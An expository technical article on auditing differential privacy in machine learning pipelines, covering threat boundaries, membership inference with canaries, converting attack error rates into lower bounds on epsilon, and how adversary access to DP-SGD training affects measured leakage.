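# Auditing machine learning pipelines: system boundaries and adversary access

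## What an audit measures and what must be fixed before it starts

An audit of a machine learning system tests a claim about what someone can learn from the system or do with it. For example, a hospital might claim that nobody can tell from its published risk model whether the model was trained on a particular patient's record. Outside safety auditors test other kinds of claims, such as a company's assurance that its chatbot will refuse dangerous requests. Privacy is easier to start with because leakage of private data has a mathematical definition, so a privacy audit can report leakage as a number with a margin of error.

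Most machine learning systems are pipelines, in which each step feeds the next. The steps may include data cleaning, pretraining on a large general dataset, fine-tuning on a smaller specialized one, filtering and serving. An auditor has to decide which parts of the pipeline the adversary (the attacker whom the audit models) can see or change. The line between those parts and the rest is the threat boundary, and its placement can determine whether the pipeline passes the audit. For example, a hospital's final model may reveal little about any patient, while its checkpoints, the copies saved during training, reveal much more.

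Privacy audits grew out of membership inference, which means guessing whether a given record was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. In an example from the lecture notes in MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, so anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in the training set learns the diagnosis. Detecting membership is also an attacker's least ambitious goal. Someone who cannot detect that a record is present cannot extract it, so a defence against membership inference protects against the worse attacks too.

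*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) traces the practical work back to Shokri, Stronati, Song and Shmatikov, who in 2017 first ran membership inference attacks on large neural networks. A year later, Yeom and colleagues introduced a version that needed much less computation. It used only the model's loss on a record, which measures how badly the model predicts that record and tends to be lower for records the model has trained on. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used the attack's success rate to compute the minimum amount that the training procedure must leak. Most of what auditors do today is a variation on that method.

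### The audit as a game

An audit can be described as a game between an adversary and a challenger, who holds the pipeline and a dataset. In each round, the challenger flips a coin and adds one planted record, the canary, to the dataset if it lands heads. On tails, the dataset stays unchanged. The challenger then runs the pipeline and gives the outputs to the adversary, who knows what the canary looks like and guesses whether it was added. Over many rounds, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of heads rounds in which the adversary guesses that the canary was added, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of tails rounds in which it makes the same guess. If the adversary learns nothing from the outputs, the two rates are equal.

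*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version as an algorithm. The algorithm allows many canaries per run and lets the adversary pass side information to the pipeline. An evaluation function then turns the guesses into either a yes or no on a claimed guarantee or an estimate of the actual leakage, depending on the purpose of the audit.

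Nothing in the game works until somebody has said what the pieces are. The MIT notes separate a security goal (what should not happen) from a threat model (what the adversary can do, see and know), and fill in both for a hospital that publishes a risk model for download. Spelled out for an audit, the hospital would need to state:

- the system: everything from the patient table to the published weights (the numbers that training adjusts), including any cleaning or tuning step that reads the table;
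- its inputs, and in particular whether one record means one patient or one visit;
- its outputs: the weights alone, or also the accuracy figures in the accompanying paper;
- what the adversary sees, which in MIT's example is the full architecture and all the final weights, but none of the checkpoints;
- what the adversary may insert, which could be nothing, or a record of its own design;
- what it already knows, such as the rough spread of patient ages and public datasets from other hospitals;
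- what counts as success: telling whether a given patient is in the data, at what rate of false alarms, and with what statistical confidence.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are not precise enough to replace such a list. In the MIT notes, an adversary who downloads the final weights has "white-box" access. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reserves "white-box" for an adversary who sees the weights at every intermediate training step. It uses "black-box" both for an adversary who sees only the final weights and for one who can only send queries. The two documents therefore give the hospital's attacker opposite labels for the same access. Annamalai and colleagues stopped using "black-box" for this reason and refer instead to end-to-end audits, in which the auditor leaves the system unmodified and works only from its inputs and final outputs.

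### Differential privacy

The claim that a privacy audit usually tests is differential privacy (DP). Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ for failure. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 20 at ε = 3, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Steinke and colleagues illustrate the scale with the highest possible accuracy at guessing a fair coin flip about one record. With δ at zero, that accuracy is e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or 73% for ε = 1 and 95% for ε = 3.

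The worst-case guarantee covers every dataset, every record and every adversary, whatever the adversary already knows. DP-SGD is the standard way to provide it when training a neural network. It works on each record's gradient, which is the change to the weights that would most quickly improve the model on that record. At every training step, DP-SGD shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no single record has too much influence, and then adds random noise in proportion to that limit.

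Two datasets that "differ in one record" can differ because one has an extra row (the add/remove convention) or because one row has different contents (the edit convention). Annamalai and colleagues point out that a guarantee for edits is typically about twice as strong as an add/remove guarantee with the same ε, because an edit amounts to one removal and one addition. An auditor who tests by adding a canary and then compares the result with an ε for edits is comparing two different quantities.

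Two properties extend DP from single computations to pipelines. Composition is the rule for adding up the privacy loss of several steps or releases that use the same data. In its simplest form, the ε's add and so do the δ's, so two models that a hospital trains on the same patients, each with ε = 1, together satisfy ε = 2. Finer accounting often gives a smaller total. Post-processing is any computation on a private output that does not touch the data again, and it cannot weaken the guarantee. Together, these rules let an auditor draw the threat boundary by counting each step's privacy loss. A step that goes back to the patient table adds to the total, while a step that reads only the private output adds nothing. If a step that reads the table is wrongly classed as post-processing, its leakage is left out of the total.

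### From an attack to a number

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound ε on leakage that holds against every adversary, provided the code does what the proof assumes. An attack gives a lower bound, since it demonstrates how much leakage at least one adversary can achieve. The true ε lies between the two. The bounds may be far apart because the proof was loose or because the attack was weak, and no general method can close the gap, since finding the tightest ε of an arbitrary algorithm is provably intractable.

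The conversion from attack to ε takes two lines. Let S be the set of outputs on which the adversary says "in". The probability of landing in S is the TPR when the canary is in the data and the FPR when it is not. These are neighbouring datasets, so the definition applies directly:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The bound holds however the adversary reaches its guess, because guessing is post-processing. The same argument applies to the outputs on which the adversary says "out" and gives ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ)/FNR), where TNR and FNR are the true and false negative rates. The auditor keeps the larger of the two bounds. If the auditor plants k records together instead of one, and δ = 0, the logarithm must be divided by k.

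Take an audit with 1,000 runs on each side. With the canary in the data the adversary says "in" 400 times, and without it 10 times. Then TPR = 0.40 and FPR = 0.01, and for any small δ the estimate is ln(40), about 3.7. (The negative side gives ln(0.99/0.60), only 0.5.)

But 3.7 is a point estimate, and another 1,000 runs might have produced 16 false positives. To claim a lower bound the auditor needs pessimistic values for both rates. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works from the exact binomial distribution. For the false positives it finds the highest true rate at which 10 or fewer in 1,000 runs would still have a 2.5% chance of turning up; that rate is 0.0183. For the true positives it finds the lowest rate at which 400 or more would have the same chance, which is 0.369. The two 2.5% risks add up to 5%, so with 95% confidence

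ε ≥ ln(0.369/0.0183) ≈ 3.0.

Nearly all of the drop from 3.7 to 3.0 comes from the false positives, because ten events are too few to estimate their rate precisely. With a hundred times as many runs and the same proportions, the bound would rise to about 3.6.

The number of runs also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can report. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that with 500 trials on each side and 99% confidence, even an adversary who never errs can establish only ε ≥ 4.54, because a few hundred runs cannot show that the false positive rate is below about 1%. An audit of that size could not refute a claim of ε = 5, even for a pipeline with no protection.

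The conversion is most useful when the two bounds contradict each other. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the public code of a new training method that was about thirty times better than the state of the art and came with a proof of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The audit added one mislabelled image to a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, then trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. The attack was simple: it guessed that a model had trained on the image if the loss on that image was below 2.64. This produced 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives, a ratio of about 28, whereas a guarantee of ε = 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.2. Even with the allowed chance of error set at one in ten billion, the lower bound on ε was 2.79. The code added too little noise because it divided by the batch size (the number of examples in a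 training step) once too often when calculating how much one record could matter. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "privacy hazards" for the pitfalls that arise when turning the mathematics into working software.

An audit that finds nothing does not establish that the implementation satisfies its privacy guarantee. The confidence level accounts for randomness in the runs, but not for attacks and canaries that nobody tried. Annamalai and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write at one point that, if the auditor fails to refute the guarantee, programmers and clients can be assured, at some level of confidence, that the implementation satisfies it. They partly concede this when they add that a loose audit, one that would pass a pipeline leaking twice what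 it should, is of little use for finding bugs. Tramèr and colleagues state explicitly that, had their image failed to expose the bug, the failure would not have confirmed the code's privacy. Jagielski and colleagues compare auditing to cryptanalysis, where people come to trust ciphers that survive serious attempts to break them, and a clean audit deserves about the same weight.

Auditors must also fix in advance the threshold at which the adversary says "in", which they have often left open. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs on 2,000 preliminary models, which they then discarded. Many others tried a range of thresholds on the final scores and reported whichever gave the largest ε. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this practice in a simulation where the true value was known. Bounds with a nominal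 error rate of 5% exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits, and more samples made the problem worse. A regulator who relied on this procedure could therefore wrongly accuse about one compliant company in five. The paper also recomputed the results of five published audits that had picked the best threshold afterwards, and valid methods gave bounds between 5% and 93% smaller. Part of that drop comes from the caution of the valid methods, not from the bias they correct.

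Some industrial tools now follow this practice too. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open auditing toolkit. One of the toolkit's methods computes both logarithms at up to 396 thresholds, puts a 95% interval around each result, and reports the largest *upper* end as the "empirical epsilon". This figure may suit an engineer who would rather overestimate a leak than miss one, but it is not a lower bound on ε, and nobody should cite it as evidence that a proved guarantee has been violated.

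### How much of the training the auditor controls

The procedure so far needs an auditor who can train the model hundreds or thousands of times. In return, it makes only two assumptions: the runs are independent, and the two sides differ only in the canary. This is feasible for small models. Tramèr and colleagues trained more than 250,000 in 50 hours on eight graphics processors, and estimate that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claimed 0.21 at 99% confidence. For a large language model, even a second training run is usually infeasible.

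Steinke and colleagues showed in 2023 how to audit differential privacy with a single training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for instance based on its loss, then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring were not, and abstains on the rest. Because all the canaries went through the same model, their scores depend on one another and the ordinary binomial interval does not apply. Their theorem instead bounds the number of correct guesses. If the training satisfies ε-DP, the number of correct guesses out of r is no more likely to reach any given threshold than the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). A positive δ adds a small correction.

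If ε = ln 3, about 1.1, each guess has at most a 75% chance of being right, so an auditor who gets 83 or more of 100 guesses right can reject ε = ln 3 at the 5% level. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 support only ε ≥ 3.5 or so. Steinke and colleagues tested an image classifier with a proved bound of ε = 4, using an adversary who saw every intermediate step, and reached a lower bound of 1.8. They had also picked the number of guesses after seeing the scores. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the experiment with a valid choice, the lower bounds fell by 34% for a model with a proved ε of 1 and by 13% for one with a proved ε of 8. The method saves an enormous amount of computation but gives looser bounds. The auditor must also still control part of the training data, because the argument depends on including or excluding examples at random.

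Outside auditors cannot randomise which records a model is trained on. A researcher or regulator auditing a model already on the market can only collect some records that were certainly in the training set and some that certainly were not, and test whether an attack can tell them apart. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) works out when this test proves anything. It compares an audit with coin flips to a randomised medical trial, and an audit without them to an observational study, which is vulnerable to confounding. Suppose the known members are books from before 2020 and the known non-members are books from after 2023. Any competent classifier can separate the two groups by vocabulary and topic, even if the "model" under audit is a constant that ignores its training data. A naive audit would then report a serious leak in a system with ε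 = 0.

Known members and non-members must be comparable, or the auditor must correct for the difference. The correction uses the propensity score, which is the probability that a record is a member given only its features, without access to the audited model. A correct guess is informative when the propensity is near 0.5, because the record's features alone don't indicate whether it is a member, but tells the auditor almost nothing when the propensity is 0.99. In one version of the method, the auditor randomly discards correct guesses, keeping all of them at a propensity of 0.5, one in four at 0.8 and about one in a hundred at 0.99, and then applies the one-run analysis to those that remain.

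The effect is large. Cebere and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on Wikipedia text and used passages from a separate text generator as non-members. They measured leakage as μ, the distance between two bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as the audit's two possible worlds. After 150 passes through the data, the uncorrected audit gave μ ≥ 1.86, while the corrected one gave between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on how they estimated the propensities.

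When emails from the Enron company served as members and an unrelated spam corpus as non-members, the two sets were so easy to separate that the valid bound fell to zero after correction. Even an official test set can differ from the training data. In a collection of wildlife photographs, a classifier could distinguish the training images from the supposedly equivalent test images fairly well. The same collection contains near-identical consecutive frames, which cause the opposite error. If a non-member is almost a copy of a member, the model responds to both in the same way and the audit misses a real leak. The propensities are also estimates, which a better classifier can refute but nobody can prove right, so a zero-run bound is always less certain than one from coin flips. However, the zero-run audit is the only one of these audits that an outsider can carry out without the developer's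 cooperation.

### Auditor access and adversary access

In most of these protocols, the auditor has powers that few attackers have. The auditor knows the result of every coin flip, designs the canary, retrains at will and discards the practice runs. These powers over the experiment are separate from the choice of what the modelled adversary may see and change. Readers cannot interpret the ε in an audit report that describes only one of the two.

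Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, separate the auditor's role from the adversary's for models that a developer updates and releases several times. The auditor owns the model or has permission to insert data, and chooses both the canary and the training phase in which it enters. The adversary cannot influence training. It sees either the full weights of the released versions or only the loss values they return for queries, and it learns the insertion phase from the auditor's protocol. A real attacker might also know the phase, for example from the date on which a customer subscribed. If no such clue exists, the audit gives the adversary information that a real attacker would lack, and the measured ε applies only to that better-informed adversary.

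Auditors often have good reason to give the adversary more access than any real attacker has, such as every intermediate checkpoint. Everything a real attacker sees is a function of what this stronger adversary sees, so by the post-processing rule the true leakage to the real attacker cannot be larger. An auditor worried about attacks that nobody has invented yet can therefore use the stronger adversary to try to bound the danger from above. A high ε under this access does not show that an attacker with only the final model could learn as much. A low ε is reassuring about that weaker attacker only to the extent that the auditor's attack came close to the best possible, because the measured ε is still a lower bound on what the stronger adversary could learn.

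An auditor may also inspect a system's internals without modelling an attacker who has access to them. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run DP software on one dataset, record the output of every noise-adding component, and replay those outputs while the software runs on a neighbouring dataset. Code that is not supposed to use the data should produce the same values both times, and if a value changes, data have leaked into it. The inputs to the noise-adding components depend on the data and may differ, but only by as much as the software declares that one record can change them. A larger difference means that the noise is too small for the guarantee. The test finds faults in the code with far less computation than thousands of training runs would need. However, no attacker would see these values or be able to freeze the noise, so the test does not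 by itself measure what an outsider could learn from those faults.

In a zero-run audit, by contrast, the auditor can have less access than an adversary. A regulator who queries a deployed model has less access than an employee with the checkpoints or a contributor who can slip records into the next training set. The regulator's bound still applies to both of them, because they can do everything the regulator did. But if the bound is zero, the regulator learns almost nothing about the risk from either.

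## What the adversary sees of a training run and what it may insert

An auditor testing a model trained with DP-SGD must decide what the adversary can see and what it can insert. The adversary may see every training step or only the finished model, and it may insert a single record or dictate what the trainer adds to the weights. With the same code and proved ε, these choices can move the measured ε from almost zero to almost the proved value.

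### DP-SGD step by step

Training starts from weights θ₀, which may be random or come from an earlier model, and repeats the same step T times. At each step the trainer

1. draws a batch by including every record independently with a small probability q;
2. computes the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch, at the current weights θₜ;
3. clips each gradient to a length of at most C, without changing its direction;
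4. adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum;
5. divides the result by the batch size B, multiplies it by the learning rate η and subtracts it from the weights.

In symbols, with g for a record's gradient and Zₜ for the noise,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · (Σ clip(g, C) + Zₜ).

Adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC. How well one step hides a record in its batch therefore depends on the noise multiplier σ and not on C. Random batches also make a record harder to detect, because it is absent from most steps, provided the adversary does not know which ones. Researchers call this privacy amplification by subsampling.

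The noise masks any vector of length C, whether the trainer computed it from a photograph or someone made it up. The privacy guarantee also holds for every choice of starting weights and learning rate, including a learning rate of zero. Auditors make use of this by letting the adversary choose any of these, which still tests the same ε.

### Two axes of access

With full visibility, the adversary receives the weights after every step. In the hidden state setting, it receives only the final weights θ_T, as does anyone who downloads a published model, though most audits also give the adversary the starting weights. With query access, it can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just a label. Each view contains the narrower ones, so narrowing the view cannot increase the true leakage.

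What the adversary may insert also varies. The most powerful adversary designs the whole dataset along with the canary. A weaker one leaves the dataset alone but inserts a gradient at each step, in any direction and at the full length C that clipping allows. A still weaker one plants a single record before training and has to accept whatever gradients the model computes from it. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, measured the gradient of such a record and found that its length changed during training and differed between architectures. A planted record may therefore have less influence than clipping allows. The weakest adversary inserts nothing, and the auditor tests an ordinary record.

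An auditor can combine any assumption about what the adversary sees with any assumption about what it may insert. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot let the adversary insert gradients throughout training but see only the final weights. Few real attackers are in that position, but comparing this adversary with one who sees everything isolates the effect of hiding the intermediate steps.

Audits of DP-SGD also use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses "black-box" for an adversary who can only query the finished model. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses it for one who also plants a record before training. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) lets its "black-box" adversary see the final weights,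 plant a record and choose the starting weights. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) uses "hidden-state" for an adversary who sees only the final model but may interfere during training, and reserves "black-box" for one who can plant records only at the start.

| Audit | What the adversary sees | What it inserts | The paper's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021, weakest attack | answers to queries | nothing; the auditor picks a random record | black-box |
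| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | every step | a gradient or a record at each step | white-box |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | the finished model | one designed record | black-box |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | final weights | one designed record and the starting weights | black-box |
| Cebere and colleagues | final weights | a gradient at chosen steps | hidden state |

### Why the proof lets the adversary see every step

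The standard proof treats training as T separate releases. Each release is a noisy sum with a known privacy guarantee, and computing the next weights from that sum and the previous weights is post-processing. Composition then adds up the privacy losses. The composition rule covers an adversary who sees all T outputs, so the proof does too, even if no one intends to publish the checkpoints.

As Nasr and colleagues explained in 2021, theorists would drop the assumption that the adversary sees every training step if they knew how. To bound the leakage of the final model alone, they would have to trace one record's influence through every gradient after it enters training, because the trainer computes each of those gradients at weights the record has already shifted. Nobody has a technique for doing this for general neural networks. The proof lets the adversary choose gradients for the same reason,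 even though people can supply only examples in most training runs.

Theorists have greatly improved the arithmetic of composition. Adding up the ε's of all the training steps gives a total above 10,000 for an accurate network, while modern accounting proves values below 10 for the same algorithm, which are still uncomfortably high. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Private training reached about 60% accuracy with a proved ε near 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to pass 80%, while models trained without privacy exceed 99%. Developers who publish a model with ε = 8 therefore have an interest in showing that an adversary with only the final weights would learn less than the proof permits.

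The proof's assumption is realistic in federated learning, where many phones or hospitals train one model together. A server sends out the current model, each participant computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates and sends out the result. Every participant therefore receives intermediate models. A participant who tampers with the software can also return an invented vector instead of a real gradient, so the 2021 audit treats gradient insertion as a practical threat here. The 2023 audit cautions that participants may not always be able to insert arbitrary gradients.

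Modi and colleagues point out that a trainer who computes all the gradients in-house and publishes no checkpoints can enforce the hidden state setting and limit outsiders to inserting records into the training data. A hospital that trains on its own patient table could do this if it never uploads its checkpoints.

### Noisy steps that add up

A toy version of training shows when seeing the individual steps helps the adversary. Suppose each of T steps produces one number, and the "model" is the sum of these numbers. Without the canary, each number is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Including the canary in a step adds 1 to that step's number, so each step has sensitivity 1.

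The convenient measure of leakage here is again μ, the distance between two bell curves. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if distinguishing its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. If a fair coin flip decides whether the canary goes in, the best adversary is right 50% of the time at μ = 0 and 69% at μ = 1. Two releases with parameters μ₁ and μ₂ have a combined μ of √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

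One step that contains the canary shifts a bell curve of width σ by 1, so it has μ = 1/σ.

If the canary is in every step, an adversary who sees all the steps gets T releases with μ = 1/σ each, which compose to √T/σ. An adversary who sees only the sum faces a shift of T. The variances of the steps add up, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√T, and μ = T/(σ√T) = √T/σ, the same as for the first adversary. When every step carries the same signal, the best test weights all the steps equally, which amounts to looking at their sum, so seeing the individual steps gives the adversary no advantage.

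If the canary enters only the first step, an adversary who sees every step looks only at that one, which gives μ = 1/σ. If the adversary sees only the sum, the same shift of 1 is mixed with the noise from all T steps, and μ falls to 1/(σ√T).

The general case follows in the same way. If the canary enters k of the T steps and the adversary knows which, μ is √k/σ with the steps visible and k/(σ√T) with only the sum. Hiding the steps therefore multiplies μ by √(k/T). For T = 100 and σ = 10:

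| Canary enters | μ, all steps visible | μ, only the sum visible |
|---|---|---|
| every step | 1 | 1 |
| every 5th step | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| every 25th step | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| the first step only | 0.1 | 0.01 |

At δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.4, a μ of 0.1 to about 0.34, and a μ of 0.01 to about 0.03.

Real training differs from the toy example because each gradient depends on the current weights. A canary that moves the weights at step 1 also changes the gradients of all the other records at steps 2 and 3. These changes can preserve the canary's trace or erase it, and most of the disagreement about the hidden state setting is over which happens.

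### What audits measured as access changed

In their 2021 audit, Nasr and colleagues added the adversary's capabilities in stages. They trained models on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and the shopping records of several thousand online customers (Purchase), and ran 1,000 trials for most attacks. With that many trials, no lower bound can exceed 5.60.

The weakest adversary could only query the finished model about a random record. On CIFAR-10, with a proved ε of 4, it correctly guessed that the record was in the training set in 1.7% of trials and wrongly guessed so in 0.2%, which gives a lower bound on ε of 0.31. Part of the gap between 0.31 and 4 is statistical, since the raw ratio of the two rates would give ln(8.5), about 2.1.

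An adversary who designed the planted record did better on all three datasets. Access to the intermediate models helped only slightly more. On the shopping records, where the proved ε was 2, an adversary with both abilities reached an ε of 0.25, and one who could also plant a new record at every step reached 0.37. Inserting gradients directly helped further.

In the last attack, the adversary controlled nearly everything. It built a dataset that the starting model already labelled perfectly, so the ordinary records produced almost no gradient, and it set the learning rate to zero so the noise would not move the weights. The lower bound on ε then reached 3.6, against a proved upper bound of 4, so the proof is close to exact for the adversary it covers. To prove a much smaller ε for DP-SGD, theorists will have to assume a weaker adversary.

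It was still unclear whether an audit could come this close to the proved ε on ordinary data. On unmodified CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, the 2021 method had measured an ε below 1, even when the adversary saw every training step and inserted gradients. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues gave the adversary the same access but measured ε differently.

The canary was a gradient of length C with a single non-zero coordinate. At each step, the trainer computed one noised sum with the canary and one without it, and the auditor recorded how far each sum extended in the canary's direction. A training run produced two observations per step, whereas earlier audits had obtained one per trained model. Two training runs gave the auditor enough observations to estimate the leakage of a single step, which it then composed over the whole run.

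They also converted error rates to μ first, and only then to ε. Because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (FNR) give

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve and the auditor inserts pessimistic values for both rates. To see why this helps, take a single Gaussian step with a true ε of about 1. The best possible adversary, if it accepts 23% false positives, gets about 31% true positives. The direct conversion turns these rates into ln(0.31/0.23), or 0.3, which makes a perfect attack look weak. It approaches the true ε only at extremely low error rates, which take a huge number of observations to measure. In one test the direct route needed 100 million observations to come close, and the route through μ needed 1,000. In exchange, the resulting ε depends on the noise really having a Gaussian shape.

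On CIFAR-10, with a network that reached 79% accuracy and a proven ε of 8, the new method gave a lower bound on ε of 5.8 with Clopper–Pearson intervals and 7.1 with Bayesian intervals. The direct conversion gave 3.6 and 5.1, respectively. The Bayesian figures are less clearly valid as lower bounds. The adversary had the same access throughout, so the 2021 result on ordinary data was low mostly because of the statistical method.

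Planted images also worked well when the adversary could see every step. For a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, the bounds were nearly tight for proved values below 10, though they were looser for a smaller network. The first 250 steps gave a larger lower bound than all 2,500 because the attack grew weaker late in training. These results qualify the 2021 finding that intermediate models add little. The earlier adversary only averaged the canary's loss over the steps or took its maximum, and using the same access more effectively revealed much more.

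Nasr and colleagues then hid the intermediate steps from the adversary. The auditor trained 1,000 models with a planted image (the canary) and 1,000 without it, and the adversary saw only the finished model's response to that image. At a proved ε of 8, the lower bound was about 1.6 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and essentially zero on a dataset of random pixels and labels. They could not say how much of the drop came from the adversary's narrower view and how much from the random batches, which also obscure the canary's signal.

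A further test shows that finished models can reveal a canary's presence almost completely. With clipping but no noise, the same kind of attack produced lower bounds between 23 and 41, and the highest bound possible with that number of observations was 44.

An auditor can also use full visibility to debug code. Nasr and colleagues introduced faults into training code with a claimed ε of 1.27. When the code clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, the audit returned an ε above 35. When the code added too little noise, the audit detected the violation at a true ε of 1.57, while methods based on the direct conversion still missed it at 2.17. However, the audit would probably miss a fault in how the code draws its batches, because it examines single steps and relies on theory for the rest.

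Annamalai and De Cristofaro took the adversary who sees only the final weights and plants one record, and let it also choose the starting weights. They trained a model without privacy on half of the available data, then used it as the starting point for private training on the other half. This model already fitted the ordinary records, so their gradients were small and the planted record, a blank image, was easier to detect. On MNIST, five passes of preliminary training cut the average size of the clipped gradients at the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51. The measured ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48, compared with a proved upper bound of 10.

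| Private training data, proved ε = 10 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records, crafted starting weights | 7.21 | 6.95 |
| "full" dataset, crafted starting weights | 6.48 | 4.96 |
| "full" dataset, ordinary starting weights | 3.41 | 0.69 |

The "full" datasets hold 30,000 and 25,000 images because the other half of each went into the preliminary training. Each figure is an average over five audits of 200 models. On CIFAR-10, the crafted starting weights raised the result sevenfold without changing what the adversary could see. An adversary could also plausibly control the starting weights in practice, since whoever publishes a pretrained model chooses them for everyone who fine-tunes it.

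At a proved ε of 1, the same audits returned 0.08 and 0.00, so 200 models are too few to reveal much about strong guarantees. The networks were small, and the one for CIFAR-10 classified only about 54% of test images correctly at ε = 10. The auditors also chose their decision threshold on the same models that they scored, which can inflate a bound. The main limitation is that they trained on the full batch, so every record took part in every step. Going by the toy example, hiding the steps should give no protection in this case. The audit therefore provides little evidence about training with small random batches, which Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave as an open question.

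### When hiding the steps helps

Cebere and colleagues directly tested the effect of hiding the intermediate models. Their adversary knew the starting weights, the dataset and the batches, but had to fix its whole sequence of gradients before training began. It put the full length C of every gradient into the same coordinate, then checked after training how far that coordinate had moved.

When the adversary inserted the canary gradient in all 250 steps, the measured ε matched the proved one for two networks on CIFAR-10. The adversary could use any coordinate, because a large network spreads the ordinary gradients over so many weights that they barely affect any single one. In a network for house prices with only 68 weights, a random coordinate was too noisy. The adversary had to simulate the training first and pick the weight that moved least, which made the audit nearly tight again. So a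 record that takes part in every step gains no extra privacy when the trainer hides the intermediate models, as in the toy example.

Next, Cebere and colleagues inserted the gradient only at every 5th step of a run five times as long, and then at every 25th step of an even longer run. The proved ε stayed the same, because steps without the canary do not add to it. The measured ε fell below the proved value, and fell further at the wider spacing. The toy example shows that this happens because the steps in between add noise on top of the canary. It predicts that μ drops to 45% of its fully visible value at the 5-step spacing and to 20% at the 25-step spacing.

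Whether that drop reflects real protection depends on how the canary affects later gradients. Theorists have settled the matter for losses with a simple shape. A loss is convex if it is bowl-shaped, and smooth if its slope changes no faster than some rate M. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) restates the key fact: with a learning rate of at most 2/M, a gradient step on such a loss never moves two sets of weights further apart. If the loss also curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least m, and the learning rate is below 2/M, each step shrinks the distance between them by a factor of

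c = max{|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηM|} < 1.

If m = 1, M = 10 and η = 0.1, then c = 0.9. After 50 steps, the displacement that a canary caused at the start has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size, and every step has added fresh noise. This effect is called privacy amplification by iteration. Under such conditions, the leakage of the final model levels off as training continues, while the bound from composition keeps growing.

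Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for such losses the argument that hiding intermediate models reduces leakage can fail completely. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss function for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together. It is therefore impossible to prove that hiding them helps for every loss.

Cebere and colleagues independently reached a similar result, but found that it depends on the batch size relative to the noise. They reduced the model to a single weight, which the canary either pushes at step 1 or does not. The adversary designs the loss so that all the other records then push the weight in one direction if it lies above a threshold and in the opposite direction if it lies below, in effect amplifying the canary's push. In simulations of 25 steps with batches of 1 to 16 records, the final weight leaked as much as the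 weight after step 1 when the batch was large relative to the noise, so hiding the earlier weights gave no protection. When the batch was small, the noise overwhelmed part of the push, and the leakage fell at first and then levelled off above zero. In the convex case of amplification by iteration, by contrast, the leakage from an early record keeps shrinking towards zero.

That constant is a problem for one approach to machine unlearning, the removal of a person's record from a model already trained on it. The approach continues noisy training until the record's influence has faded, but in a neural network some of the influence may never fade, however many steps the trainer adds.

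Nobody has shown that a real dataset and architecture would amplify a canary in this way. The adversary in the simulation designs the loss, and Cebere and colleagues think a single planted record is unlikely to steer the gradients of real training data as effectively.

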